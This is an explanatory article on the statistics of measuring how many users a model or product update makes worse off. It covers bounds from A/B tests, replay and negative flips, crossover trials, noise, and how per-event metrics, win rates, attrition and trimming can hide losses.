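Kallus proves that averaging the limits over all recorded traits gives the tightest range the data allow. In a simulation with seven traits, the range shrinks from 0–50% to a single value of 25% as the traits become better predictors. But the range narrows to a single value only in degenerate cases, where everyone with the same traits has the same outcome under at least one of the models. For example, if a feature never worked with the old model, nobody who depended on it can lose from the update.

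To show what traits can reveal, Kallus reanalysed an experiment with unemployed people in France. Some received only the standard benefits, while others could also get counselling from a public or a private provider. The outcome was whether they found work within six months. Switching everyone from private to public counselling would have had a slightly positive average effect, so a policymaker might well have approved the change. But when Kallus used the participants' traits, the lower limit on the share of people hurt rose from zero to above zero, even after allowing for sampling error, so some people would have remained unemployed because of the switch. The traits were not very informative, and the range of possible shares stayed wide.

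The analysis proves that some users lose, but not which ones. Kallus suggests starting with users whose traits are associated with a negative average effect, since they account for the entire lower limit on the share hurt, as the writers do in the retention example. A developer could let the writers keep the old model and switch only the coders. Retention would then be 70% instead of 65%, and the share hurt would be between 0% and 20%. The data are always consistent with such a policy hurting nobody, but they can rarely prove it.

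### Bounds for outcomes of any size

For outcomes such as hours or tasks, one can turn the outcome into a yes/no question by choosing a threshold. Suppose 22% of users would finish 20 tasks or fewer with the old model and 30% would with the new one. Then at least 8% of users would finish more than 20 with the old model but not with the new one, and all of them lose. The same reasoning works at any threshold t, so

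share made worse off ≥ (share at or below t, new) − (share at or below t, old).

To get the upper limit, count people who certainly don't lose. Anyone with at most t under the old model and at least t under the new one is in this category, so

share made worse off ≤ 1 − [(share at or below t, old) − (share below t, new)].

The developer tries every threshold and keeps the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit, which are called the *Makarov bounds*. With only two possible outcomes, these bounds reduce to the formula for yes/no outcomes. In the opening example, no threshold gives a lower limit above 0% or an upper limit below 80%, so the two matchings in the table are the extremes.

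The 50-point requirement for yes/no outcomes also applies to any threshold. If the share of users above a threshold rises by more than 50 percentage points, say from 20% to 75%, then most users gained. Without information about users' traits, an A/B test cannot prove that most users gained unless the share rises by that much at some threshold. Few updates to a product that already works are likely to meet this requirement. Frandsen and Lefgren (2018), in *Partial Identification of the Distribution of Treatment Effects*, observe that such bounds often cannot rule out harm to a substantial majority, even when the average effect is positive.

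Information about users also helps here. Suppose the developer in the opening example could predict from each user's history exactly how many tasks that user would finish with the old model. Subtracting each user's prediction from their outcome gives zero for everyone in the old-model group. In the new-model group, the results are 0, 0, 0, 0 and +5 if nobody loses, but +9, −1, −1, −1 and −1 if four groups lose. The developer can now tell the two cases apart from the A/B test data.

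Real predictions are much less accurate, but Fava's method uses the same idea. Subtracting the same predicted value from both of a user's potential outcomes leaves the individual effect unchanged, so the Makarov bounds for the adjusted outcomes are valid even when the predictions are poor, though poor predictions make them wider. The predictions can therefore come from any machine-learning model, provided that it is fitted on different data from those used to calculate the bounds.

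Fava applied the method to five experiments that randomly offered people small loans, or larger ones in Egypt. None showed a statistically significant average effect on household income. The table gives the estimated limits on the share of households whose income the offer lowered.

| Experiment | Average effect on yearly income | Share made worse off, without traits | Share made worse off, with traits |
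|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia, 2009 | +$609 | 4.0% to 97.3% | 10.8% to 94.6% |
| Egypt, 2016 | +$1,224 | 0.9% to 96.6% | 26.0% to 78.7% |
| Philippines, 2006 | +$1,374 | 7.1% to 93.1% | 8.3% to 97.1% |
| Philippines, 2010 | +$110 | 2.2% to 95.1% | 14.5% to 73.9% |
| South Africa, 2004 | −$520 | 3.3% to 91.3% | 2.8% to 87.6% |

In Egypt, at least a quarter of households were worse off with the larger loan and at least a fifth were better off, although the average effect was indistinguishable from zero. Most of the improvement in the Egyptian estimates came from using household traits, which barely helped in South Africa. In all five experiments, the range for the share of households that lost includes 50%, so whether most households lost is unknown. Fava adds that the losses may be small and a normal result of risky investments, in which case taking the loan could still have been sensible.

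These percentages have sampling error because they are estimated from samples of 548 to 1,964 households. All five lower limits are statistically significant at the 10% level, and four are significant at the 5% level. Fava also offers a stricter procedure with a guarantee that holds for samples of any size, but it gave a range of 0% to 100% in all of these experiments.

### Confidence intervals for the people in the test

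Caughey and colleagues developed another method in 2023, which covers only the people who took part in an experiment and relies only on the random assignment. To test the claim that at most 50 participants gained, they assume the case most favourable to it, in which all 50 were in the treated group and had its best results. If the other treated participants still rank too high for chance to explain, they conclude that more than 50 gained. Repeating the test with other numbers gives a lower confidence limit on how many participants gained. Replacing "gained" with "gained more than c" gives limits for the quantiles of the individual effects, including the median.

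Chen and Li (2024), in *Enhanced inference for distributions and quantiles of individual treatment effects*, show that the original method can be far too cautious. In an education experiment with 233 units, of which 164 received the treatment, it finds with 90% confidence that at least 88 units (38%) benefited. But it gets this number by assuming that all the units that would benefit happened to be in the treated group. If so, 88 of the 164 treated units (54%) benefited. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so we can expect about half of all 233 units to benefit. Chen and Li turn this reasoning into valid confidence intervals.

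The difference matters for A/B tests, which often split users equally. With an equal split, the original method can never show that more than half of the participants gained, however well the new model does. The improved methods don't have this limit, but they also give only bounds. For an update with the same outcomes as the one in the opening example, no confidence interval can reliably exclude either 0% or 80% losers, because both are consistent with the data.

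### Direct and indirect harm

A new model might give better answers but take longer, so some people use it less often. *Path-specific harm decomposition*, from September 2026, distinguishes the harm a change causes directly from the harm it causes through an intermediate step, such as how often people use the product. In this example, direct harm is the share of users who would be worse off with the new model if they used it as often as they would have used the old one. Indirect harm is the share who, given the new model, are worse off because their frequency of use has changed.

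Both definitions involve the outcome a user would have if they used the new model exactly as often as they would have used the old one. No user in an A/B test ever has this outcome. To estimate how such outcomes are distributed, the paper has to assume that frequency of use is as good as random among users with the same traits and the same model. That is doubtful if, for instance, people with urgent deadlines use the assistant more and also finish more tasks. Under this assumption, the paper applies the Makarov bounds to each channel.

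A developer that controls the intermediate step can obtain the missing distribution more simply, without the doubtful assumption. In Microsoft's Copilot experiment, the candidate model came with new settings for when suggestions appear. A test could add a group with the new model and the old settings. It would still only put bounds on the share of users hurt by the model and the share hurt by the settings.

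### Assumptions that give an exact answer

If a developer assumes how each user's two outcomes are related, they can calculate an exact share of users made worse off. In the opening example, different assumptions give different shares from the same data.

| Assumption | Share made worse off |
|---|---|
| The update has the same effect on everyone | contradicted by the data |
| The update makes nobody worse off | 0% |
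| Users keep their ranks | 0% |
| A user's two outcomes are unrelated | 40% |

The data can refute the first of these assumptions. If everyone gained one task, the new outcomes would be 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Assuming that nobody loses is sometimes reasonable, for instance if an update only adds an optional button, but whether anyone loses is what the developer wants to find out.

The most common assumption is *rank invariance*, which means that the user who would do best with the old model would also do best with the new one, and so on down the list. One can then match the two sorted lists of outcomes entry by entry and treat each quantile effect as the effect on an individual. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) uses this assumption to conclude that about 90% of borrowers would gain from mandatory regular repayments. Fava objects that the assumption rules out even two people having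 the same outcome without a treatment but different outcomes with it.

Users are unlikely to keep the same ranks after a model update. When a model gets better at one language or one kind of task, the users who need that improvement move past others who don't. In the example where outcomes of 1, 3 and 5 become 6, 2 and 4, a developer who assumed unchanged ranks would report that every user gained one task, when two-thirds of them lost one.

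The opposite extreme, that a user's two outcomes are unrelated, is just as implausible. Someone who had a busy month at work would probably have finished many tasks with either model. The assumption makes more sense within a group of very similar users whose results differ only by luck, but "made worse off" then means something different. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) says the figure is a proportion of people only if each person has a fixed response to each option. Chatbots often vary their answers at random, so a user might succeed with the old model once and fail with it on a second try. If every user has a 50% chance of success with either model, as in Kallus's example, the 25% made worse off is each user's chance of succeeding with the old model and failing with the new one, and the update has not changed anyone's chance of success.

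Frandsen and Lefgren propose a weaker assumption, which narrows the bounds without giving an exact answer. They assume that the higher a person's outcome under one option, the more favourable the range of outcomes that person faces under the other. This excludes the case in the opening table where four groups lose, because there the users who do worst with the old model do best with the new one. The assumption permits the two outcomes to be unrelated, so 40% of users could still lose.

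They applied the assumption to a KIPP network charter school in Lynn, Massachusetts. Their bounds imply that a substantial majority of pupils did better in maths than they would have done at a traditional school. Pupils who would have done badly elsewhere were especially likely to benefit.

If recorded traits predict outcomes well under both options, researchers can also partly test the assumption by checking whether people with high predicted outcomes under one option also have high predicted outcomes under the other. Frandsen and Lefgren advise caution where a characteristic that helps people under one option harms them under the other. A model update could easily create such a case, because the people who get the most out of the old model may be those who have spent months learning how to phrase requests for it, and those habits could hurt their results with the new one.

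## Testing both models on the same user or prompt

In an A/B test, each user has only one of the models, so half of the outcomes are unknown. Software developers can partly get around this by running a saved prompt through both models and comparing the answers, which researchers call *replay*. A doctor, by contrast, cannot give one patient two drugs and see how each would have worked alone.

Suppose a developer replays 100 prompts with known answers, and accuracy rises from 80% with the old model to 85% with the new one. A prompt that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong is a *negative flip*, and the reverse is a *positive flip*. The *negative flip rate* is the number of negative flips divided by the number of prompts. The new model gets 15 prompts wrong, and the old model may have got all, some or none of those right, so the negative flip rate can be anywhere from 0% to 15%.

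| | Fewest flips | Unrelated errors | Most flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with both models | 80 | 68 | 65 |
| Positive flips | 5 | 17 | 20 |
| Negative flips | 0 | 12 | 15 |
| Wrong with both models | 15 | 3 | 0 |

The two accuracy figures give only the range, as the two success rates in an A/B test do, but replay gives the actual number.

Published rates are not always comparable. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the number of prompts the old model got right, which would turn a 15% rate into 19%.

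### From prompts to users

An update with a low flip rate can still leave many users worse off. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of software that tags people's photos. An update can make the tags more accurate overall while one person's searches stop finding the right pictures.

The developer can calculate the individual effect on accuracy by subtracting each user's negative flips from that user's positive flips and dividing by the number of prompts the user sent. The developer can then find the mean and median effect and the share of users for whom the effect is negative. Suppose the 100 prompts come from ten users who sent ten each. The table shows three ways accuracy could rise from 80% to 85%.

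| What happens | Negative flips | Users worse off |
|---|---|---|
| All start at 8 right; eight rise to 10, one falls to 3 and one to 2 | 15 | 2 of 10 |
| All start at 8 right; five rise to 10 and five fall to 7 | 15 | 5 of 10 |
| Seven fall from 10 right to 9; the other three rise from 10 in total to 22 | 7 | 7 of 10 |

The last row has the fewest negative flips but the most users who are worse off. Counting flips this way also assumes that a lost answer matters as much as a gained one. Träuble and colleagues think a lost answer may matter more, because unexpected errors erode trust. If a negative flip counts three times as much as a positive one, a user with two positive flips and one negative flip is worse off.

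Many real prompts have no single right answer, so a person or an AI model has to grade the responses. If the grader is an AI model, the developer must use the same one for both sets of answers. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini as the judge, the regression rate was 28.0% with one set of instructions and 11.5% with another. A developer who updated the grader along with the product could mistake changes in the grading for changes in the answers.

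### How often updates break what worked

Software engineers call an update *backward compatible* if whatever worked before still works. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to machine learning. They trained a simple model to predict deaths in hospital from 200 examples, then trained it again on 5,000. The second version was better overall but repeated only 40% of the first version's correct predictions.

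*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defined the negative flip rate and measured it in image classifiers. It found that flips occur even when the new model is no better than the old one. Two classifiers with the same design and training data, but different random starting points, both reached 78.3% accuracy and differed on 10.4% of the test images. Replacing one with the other would therefore cause negative flips on about 5.2% of the images. When a larger classifier replaced a smaller one, the error rate fell from 30.2% to 25.9%, but there were negative flips on 4.9% of the images.

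In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) adapted Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 to a multiple-choice test of language understanding. Accuracy rose only from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of the answers went from right to wrong and 10.44% from wrong to right. In summaries of conversations, the average score also rose slightly, but 49% of the summaries scored lower than before.

More recent models show the same pattern. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran each of 900 public test items 50 times on each of three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted an item as reliably worse only if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant.

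| Update | Test | Change in average accuracy (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
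| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

These percentages are probably higher than a typical user would see, because Xu and Wu picked tests that the models sometimes pass and sometimes fail. The 3.9-point fall in following instructions shrinks to 0.04 points if the grader overlooks small formatting errors, so a company whose software reads the answers could be worse off, while a person reading the same answers might not notice a difference.

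### Training a model to keep the old one's successes

Yan and colleagues reduce negative flips with a method called *focal distillation*, which adds a penalty during training when the new model's outputs differ from the old model's. In their main setting, the penalty counts six times as much for images the old model classified correctly, so the new model learns to match the old one mainly on those images.

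For the update from the smaller classifier to the larger one, the results per 10,000 test images were as follows.

| | Ordinary training | Focal distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Negative flips | 489 | 292 |
| Positive flips | 928 | 663 |
| Total errors of the new model | 2,585 | 2,653 |

The method prevents 197 negative flips but also 265 positive ones, so average accuracy is about 0.7 points lower than with ordinary training. The new model is still more accurate than the old one. Whether the method is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to lose a right answer than to fail to gain a new one.

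Later methods can sometimes reduce negative flips without much change in the overall error rate. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) studied image classifiers that had to learn new categories. One version of its method cut negative flips from 9.15% to 6.09% and left the overall error rate almost unchanged, but it requires training an additional model as a teacher. Another version cut negative flips to 6.02% but raised the error rate from 32.9% to 34.1%.

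Echterhoff and colleagues train a small add-on for the new language model. Wherever the adapted model predicts the next piece of text wrongly, training pulls it towards the old model's prediction. In the Llama example, the add-on cut negative flips by 40% and raised accuracy to 79.5%. But for an update to Microsoft's small Phi model, it lowered accuracy on school maths problems from 30% to 27% and hardly changed the number of flips. The old Phi had solved only 3% of the problems, so it had few correct answers to preserve.

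The benefit can also differ between users. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tailored the training penalty to individual users. One variant improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by 72% for one simulated user and worsened it by 21% for another.

A developer could instead keep the old model running and send it the prompts that the new one is likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs of negative flips in updates to small open models. The new model's confidence predicted them best on multiple-choice questions and simpler maths. On harder maths and code, the change in an answer's probability between the two models was more often useful. No sign worked best for every task and update.

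### What replay misses

Replay holds the prompt fixed, but users change their prompts when the model changes. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to recreate a picture by describing it to an image generator. People using DALL-E 3 came closer to the target than people using its predecessor, DALL-E 2. Running the DALL-E 2 group's prompts through DALL-E 3 produced 51% of the improvement. The rest came from the DALL-E 3 group writing prompts that suited the newer model. Their prompts were 24% longer on average.

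In that experiment, replay would have understated the average benefit by about half. Replay can also overstate the benefit if habits learned with the old model hurt users' results with the new one. Bansal and colleagues studied this with a game in which players inspected 150 objects with help from an AI. For each object, a player could solve the problem without the AI for no reward or accept the AI's advice, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. Players had to learn from experience which kinds of object the AI got wrong.

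Halfway through, the AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. Players' scores improved if the update introduced no new errors. Otherwise, players did worse than they would have with the old AI, because they had to learn again when to trust it. The payoffs help explain this, since one mistake could outweigh the benefit of the update. A player who always knew when to trust the AI would gain 15 cents over the remaining 75 objects, averaging 3.4 cents per object instead of 3.2, but wrongly trusting the AI once would cost 16 cents.

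Conversations are also hard to compare because a user's second message depends on the first answer. If a developer replays a saved conversation, the new model receives messages that the user wrote in reply to the old model. Simulated users can continue the conversation, but then the test depends on how realistic they are. The developer also can't tell from a replay whether a better answer led the user to finish a project, learn something or make a better decision.

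### Switching users between models

To observe how people actually work with each model, a developer can switch each user between the two models several times, in random order, and compare the user's average outcomes with each. Medical researchers call this a *repeated crossover trial*. *Response heterogeneity*, a paper on psychiatry and chronic pain, explains that repeating each treatment in the same person can show whether people respond to it differently. Such trials are rare in medicine because they take a long time and cost a lot. Switching an AI model is much cheaper because the developer can do it every week without a clinic visit.

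Even so, a user never has both models in the same week, so the trial estimates the average effect on that user over several periods. It can show a lasting difference only if the effect is reasonably stable.

The trial can also mislead if one model's effects carry over into the next period. Suppose the new model writes code quickly but leaves bugs that a programmer discovers a week later. If the programmer has switched to the old model by then, the time spent fixing the bugs counts against the old model. Doctors testing drugs can wait for the first drug to leave the body, but waiting won't remove bad code from a project or make users forget what they have learned.

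Learning causes a related problem. Suppose a user completes one more task each week than the week before, whichever model they have. In the order old, new, old, new, the new model appears to add one task a week. In the order old, new, new, old, the two models appear equal. Random orders balance such trends across many users, but not necessarily for each one. In Bansal and colleagues' game, players' performance dropped after an incompatible update and then settled. This suggests that short periods on each model would mostly measure the disruption, while longer periods leave time for fewer switches.

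Finally, users may notice which model they are using. They might rate a familiar style more highly, or save their hardest work for the week when their favourite model returns. Hiding the model's name helps only if users can't recognise the model from its answers.

### When noise looks like harm

Even a well-run switching trial can greatly exaggerate the number of users who are worse off. Suppose every user truly gains 1 point, and each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 3 points because some weeks are busier than others. If each user is measured once per model, the difference between the two measurements includes noise from both, so the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points. If the noise follows a normal distribution, 41% of users appear to be worse off, by about 3 points on average, even though every user gained.

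*Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials* (Takeda and Sawabe, 2026) describes the same mistake in nutrition research, where people often sort participants into "responders" and "non-responders" after measuring each person's change only once. The paper recommends checking how much results vary in a comparison group. For a model update, a developer could compare users' outcomes in two periods with the old model. If those differences vary as much as the differences between the old and new models, noise may explain most of the apparent winners and losers. If the differences between models vary more, that only hints that the update affects users differently, because other factors, such as unequal dropout, could also cause the extra variation.

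Repeated measurements give stronger evidence. If each user has k separate measurements per model and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, then

variance of measured effects = variance of true effects + 2σ²/k.

The developer can use a *variance decomposition*, which estimates σ from how much a user's results vary under the same model, then subtracts the noise term to see how much variation is left. The next table compares the original case, in which everyone gains 1 point, with one in which true effects follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, so 31% of users really lose.

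| Measurements per model | Appear to lose when nobody does | Appear to lose when 31% do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 42% |
| 4 | 32% | 37% |
| 9 | 24% | 34% |
| 25 | 12% | 32% |
| 100 | 1% | 31% |

With one measurement per model, the two cases look almost the same. With nine, noise adds only 18/9 = 2 to the variance of the measured effects. A measured variance of 2 would then be all noise, while a variance of 6 would include 4 from real differences between users. To convert the variance of those real differences into a share of users who are worse off, the developer also needs to know or assume the shape of the distribution. Without it, Cantelli's inequality gives only a loose limit on that share.

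The same calculation improves the estimate for each user. With nine measurements per model and a true variance of 4, two-thirds of the variation in measured effects reflects real differences between users, so the best estimate for a user is one-third of the way from their measured effect to the average. A measured loss of 2 points becomes an estimated loss of 1. With only one measurement, the same measured loss becomes an estimated gain of about 0.5.

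Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) used this kind of adjustment, called *shrinkage*, in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, a study of 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI. When they used the same X-rays to measure each radiologist's skill and the benefit of AI, less accurate radiologists seemed to gain more. Noise can create this pattern, because a radiologist who happened to do badly without AI would probably do better the next time even without AI. When they used separate X-rays for the two measurements, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

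Developers can make a similar mistake by testing an update only on prompts that the old model got right, since the new model can then match the old one but never improve on it. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, ran 2,000 questions ten times each through Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Among the questions that Llama 3 nearly always got right, Llama 3.1 did reliably worse on 105 and reliably better on none. Across the whole test, it did worse on 10.3% of questions and better on 11.0%.

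### Randomness in the model's answers

Replay has its own noise, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Single runs can therefore produce negative flips even when nothing has changed, as in Kallus's coin-toss example. Xu and Wu tested the reliability of single runs by picking one of the 50 answers at random for each item and model. Across all their comparisons, this produced 175 negative flips, of which only 87 were on items that had become reliably worse and 8 were on items that had become reliably better. The single runs also missed more than half of the 202 cases in which an item had become reliably worse.

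*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the randomness in a model's answers from the variation between questions. Running each question many times averages out the randomness in the answers, but only adding questions reduces the error from sampling a particular set. Wang found that the randomness in the answers was usually the larger source of noise when comparing two models on the same questions. On a test of 164 programming problems, pairing the answers by question and averaging repeated runs reduced the smallest detectable difference from about 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. Wang notes that people can't forget their earlier thoughts and start afresh. A switching trial therefore can't isolate randomness in the same way.

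To estimate effects on users, the developer has to separate three sources of variation. If each user supplies n prompts and the developer runs each prompt r times per model, then

variance of measured effects = variance between users + (variance between a user's prompts)/n + 2 × (variance between runs)/(nr).

The middle term reflects how much the update's effect varies across a user's prompts. Extra runs shrink only the last term, so a hundred runs of five prompts may still give a poor estimate of the update's effect on a user who sends a thousand different ones.

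More runs also don't prevent users unaffected by the update from appearing worse off. Suppose every user supplies 20 prompts and both models have a 50% chance of getting each one right. After one run per model, 44% of users appear to be worse off, and the typical error in a user's measured change in accuracy is 16 percentage points. Ten runs per model reduce that error to 5 points, but about 48% of users now appear to be worse off, because exact ties are rarer and the other users are equally likely to show a small loss or a small gain. The developer therefore has to decide how large a loss must be before it counts, as Xu and Wu did for test items with their 20-point threshold.

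## What common product metrics count

The methods described so far give each user one outcome. Many of the metrics developers track, such as the average rating per conversation or the share of comparisons a model wins, are instead averages over events. Heavier users produce more events, so they have more influence on the average.

In a hypothetical example, an update affects ten users. One of them has 91 conversations in a month and gains 5 points in each. The other nine have one conversation each and lose 10 points in it.

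| What the developer averages over | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | (91 × 5 − 9 × 10)/100 | +3.65 |
| Users, each scored by their average conversation | (5 − 9 × 10)/10 | −8.5 |
| Users, each scored by their total for the month | (455 − 90)/10 | +36.5 |

Nine of the ten users are worse off whichever figure the developer reports. The last two rows both average over users, but they have opposite signs because they use different outcomes. The monthly total is a sensible outcome if a point is a minute saved, since the heavy user saves 455 minutes. If points measure the quality of the advice, the average conversation probably describes a user's experience better.

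The first two rows are related by a formula:

mean per conversation = mean per user + (covariance of conversations and effect)/(mean conversations per user).

The covariance is positive when heavier users gain more per conversation. Here the last term is 121.5/10 = 12.15, which turns −8.5 into +3.65. If the effect were unrelated to usage, the two means would be equal.

Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *A Dirty Dozen*, describe the same choice in web experiments at Microsoft. An analyst can divide all clicks by all page views, or calculate each user's click rate and average the rates. They prefer the second method, partly because it gives every user equal weight and is less sensitive to extreme users.

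Weighting users equally doesn't help if the update changes how much people use the product. When Microsoft moved a block of links higher on the MSN home page, the average user's click rate on it fell by 40%. Clicks rose by 74%, but the number of times people saw the block rose by 200%. Similarly, a chatbot user who used to get 8 good answers to 10 questions might ask a faster model 30 questions and get 18 good answers. The success rate drops from 80% to 60%, while the number of good answers more than doubles. Dmitriev and colleagues recommend always reporting the numerator and denominator alongside the ratio.

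### How unevenly people use AI assistants

Whether a metric counts conversations or users matters more when a few people account for much of the use. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) examines a tool that searches and summarises medical records. The 20% of users classed as power users carried out 59% of the tasks. If an update raised their outcomes by one point per task and lowered everyone else's by the same amount, the mean per task would rise by 0.59 − 0.41 = 0.18 points, but 80% of users would be worse off. The paper defines power users by their tasks per active day, so the 20% with the most tasks overall may account for a larger share.

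Use of general-purpose assistants is also uneven. A ChatGPT Plus subscriber at the 95th percentile uses seven times as much of the model's reasoning as the median subscriber, according to OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026). VentureBeat's *OpenAI report reveals a 6x productivity gap between AI power users* reports that, within companies, employees at the 95th percentile send six times as many messages as the median employee, and 17 times as many about coding. These ratios leave out the top 5% of users, so they don't show how much of the total use comes from the heaviest users.

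AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, can widen the gap. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of active users with personal accounts used Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, in a 28-day period. But Codex produced 16.5% of the tokens (small units of text) that ChatGPT and Codex generated for personal accounts. An average over tokens would therefore give Codex users more than 16 times the weight that an average over users would. Token counts probably exaggerate how unevenly the benefits are spread, since an agent may generate a lot of text for one task.

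Heavy users also differ from other users in ways that could affect whether an update suits them. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *How Organizations Use AI* that early-career workers send many more messages than senior ones. If a product has many early-career users, an average over messages therefore mostly reflects how well the model serves them. Among companies, the 10% that use AI most generate 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as typical firms, according to OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026).

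### Win rates

Developers often compare two models by showing people an answer from each and asking which is better. The new model's *win rate* is the share of these comparisons in which people prefer its answer. If the new model is better by 1 point in 60% of comparisons and worse by 3 points in the other 40%, its win rate is 60%, but the mean change is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points.

If there are no ties and the win rate is w, the mean falls whenever the average loss is more than w/(1 − w) times the average win. At a 60% win rate, the average loss has to be more than 1.5 times the average win for the mean to fall, but at 52% an average loss only 9% larger is enough.

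Like a median, a win rate doesn't account for the size of each difference, but it counts comparisons rather than users. The next table shows three ways that 100 votes from ten users could give the new model a 64% win rate.

| How the users vote | Users who mostly prefer the new model |
|---|---|
| One casts 55 votes, all for the new model; nine cast 5 each, one of them for the new model | 1 of 10 |
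| All cast 10 votes; four always choose the new model and six choose it 4 times | 4 of 10 |
| All cast 10 votes; eight choose the new model 8 times and two never do | 8 of 10 |

Limiting everyone to the same number of votes would prevent the first case but not the second. To find out whether most users prefer the new model, the developer has to record who cast each vote and calculate a win rate for each user.

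Public leaderboards usually pool the votes. On Arena, formerly LMArena, visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. Arena's *FAQ* invites them to vote as often as they like. The site then fits a *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each AI model a single score and assumes that

chance that x beats y = 1/(1 + e^−(score of x − score of y)),

whoever is voting. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* presents the code behind the rankings. It can reweight votes to treat models with few comparisons fairly, but its basic example uses only the names of the two models and the winner, so it has no way to give each voter equal weight.

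*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) uses an example with six models, a to f, to show that pooling votes can hide differences between populations. In one population, 60% of people rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them in reverse. In another, ten equal groups have ten different rankings, but the vote between any two models splits 60 to 40 just as in the first. The leaderboard puts a, b and c on top in both cases. If people try the top three, everyone in the second population finds their favourite model, while 40% of the first find only the three they like least.

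Haghtalab and colleagues then simulated users whose tastes followed Arena's results for 20 models in different categories of prompt. They counted a list of the top k models as failing if more than 1/k of users would prefer some excluded model to everything on the list. When people with the same kind of task had similar tastes, the standard ranking's top-four and top-five lists failed. An alternative method's lists passed at every length, but the method requires control over which models each person compares, so Arena could not apply it to existing votes. A longer list of good models would also do little for users of a product that offers only one model.

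### Users who leave

Per-session metrics also stop counting people once they quit. For example, suppose ten users each have ten sessions with the old model. Five of them rate every session 8 and five rate every session 4, for an average of 6. The new model lowers everyone's ratings by one point, and the five less satisfied users quit after a single session. That leaves 50 sessions rated 7 and five rated 3, so the average per session rises to 6.6 even though every user is less satisfied.

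Averaging over users gives 5, which correctly shows a decline. But if the five had left before rating anything, the average over the remaining users would be 7. The developer can avoid this by including everyone assigned to each model, whether or not they come back. This requires an outcome that can be measured even for users who leave, such as the number of tasks finished with the product. That number is zero after someone leaves, although they may be finishing the same tasks with a rival product.

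An average over events can change because some events stop happening, even when the users stay. In another experiment described by Dmitriev and colleagues, links on the MSN home page opened in a new browser tab, and the page's average loading time went up by 8.3%. People no longer needed the back button to return to the page, so the average included far fewer quick reloads. Similarly, if a chatbot starts answering questions fully the first time, users could stop asking the easy follow-up questions that used to raise its average rating per message.

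Users can also move between subgroups. Microsoft tested a new ranking algorithm for Bing and split users by whether they had seen a certain type of link. Sessions per user rose in both subgroups but didn't change significantly overall. The algorithm had caused some users to stop seeing the links. These users were less active than the others in the subgroup they left and more active than those in the subgroup they joined, so both averages rose. If a developer splits users by whether they tried a feature, and the update affects who tries it, the average can rise in every subgroup even if no user has gained.

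### Removing extreme values

Analysts often limit the influence of extreme values, because a few very heavy users can make a metric too noisy to show small changes. They can do this by *trimming*, which drops the extreme values, or by *capping*, which replaces them with a fixed limit. Both reduce the standard deviation of the outcome, σ, and so the number of users an A/B test needs. *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments* (Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues, 2023) uses a rule of thumb that each group needs about 16σ²/δ² users, where δ is the smallest change worth detecting. In the paper's example, a large online shop would need 9.2 billion users in each group to detect a 0.02% change in revenue. Halving σ would reduce that number by three-quarters.

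Both methods change which effect the test estimates. In the next table, each group has 100 users, and everyone scores 50 with the old model.

| Scores with the new model | Average effect | Average effect after trimming the top and bottom 10% of each group |
|---|---|---|
| 90 users score 49 and ten score 70 | +1.1 | −1 |
| 95 users score 51 and five score 0 | −1.55 | +1 |

Trimming reverses the sign in both rows because it removes large gains from one and grave losses from the other. The trimmed figures match what most users experienced only because everyone started with the same score. In the earlier example, where outcomes of 1, 3 and 5 tasks became 6, 2 and 4, dropping the top and bottom third of each group leaves 3 before the update and 4 after. The update then appears to add one task, although two-thirds of users finish one fewer.

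A filter can also remove different kinds of people from the two groups. When Microsoft lengthened a slide show on the MSN home page from 12 to 16 slides, engagement seemed to fall because some people clicked through so many slides that a filter misclassified them as bots and excluded them. After the team adjusted the filter, the same experiment showed a large increase in engagement. Heavy users of AI agents might look like bots for similar reasons. Dmitriev and colleagues advise counting how many values the filter changes or removes in each group.

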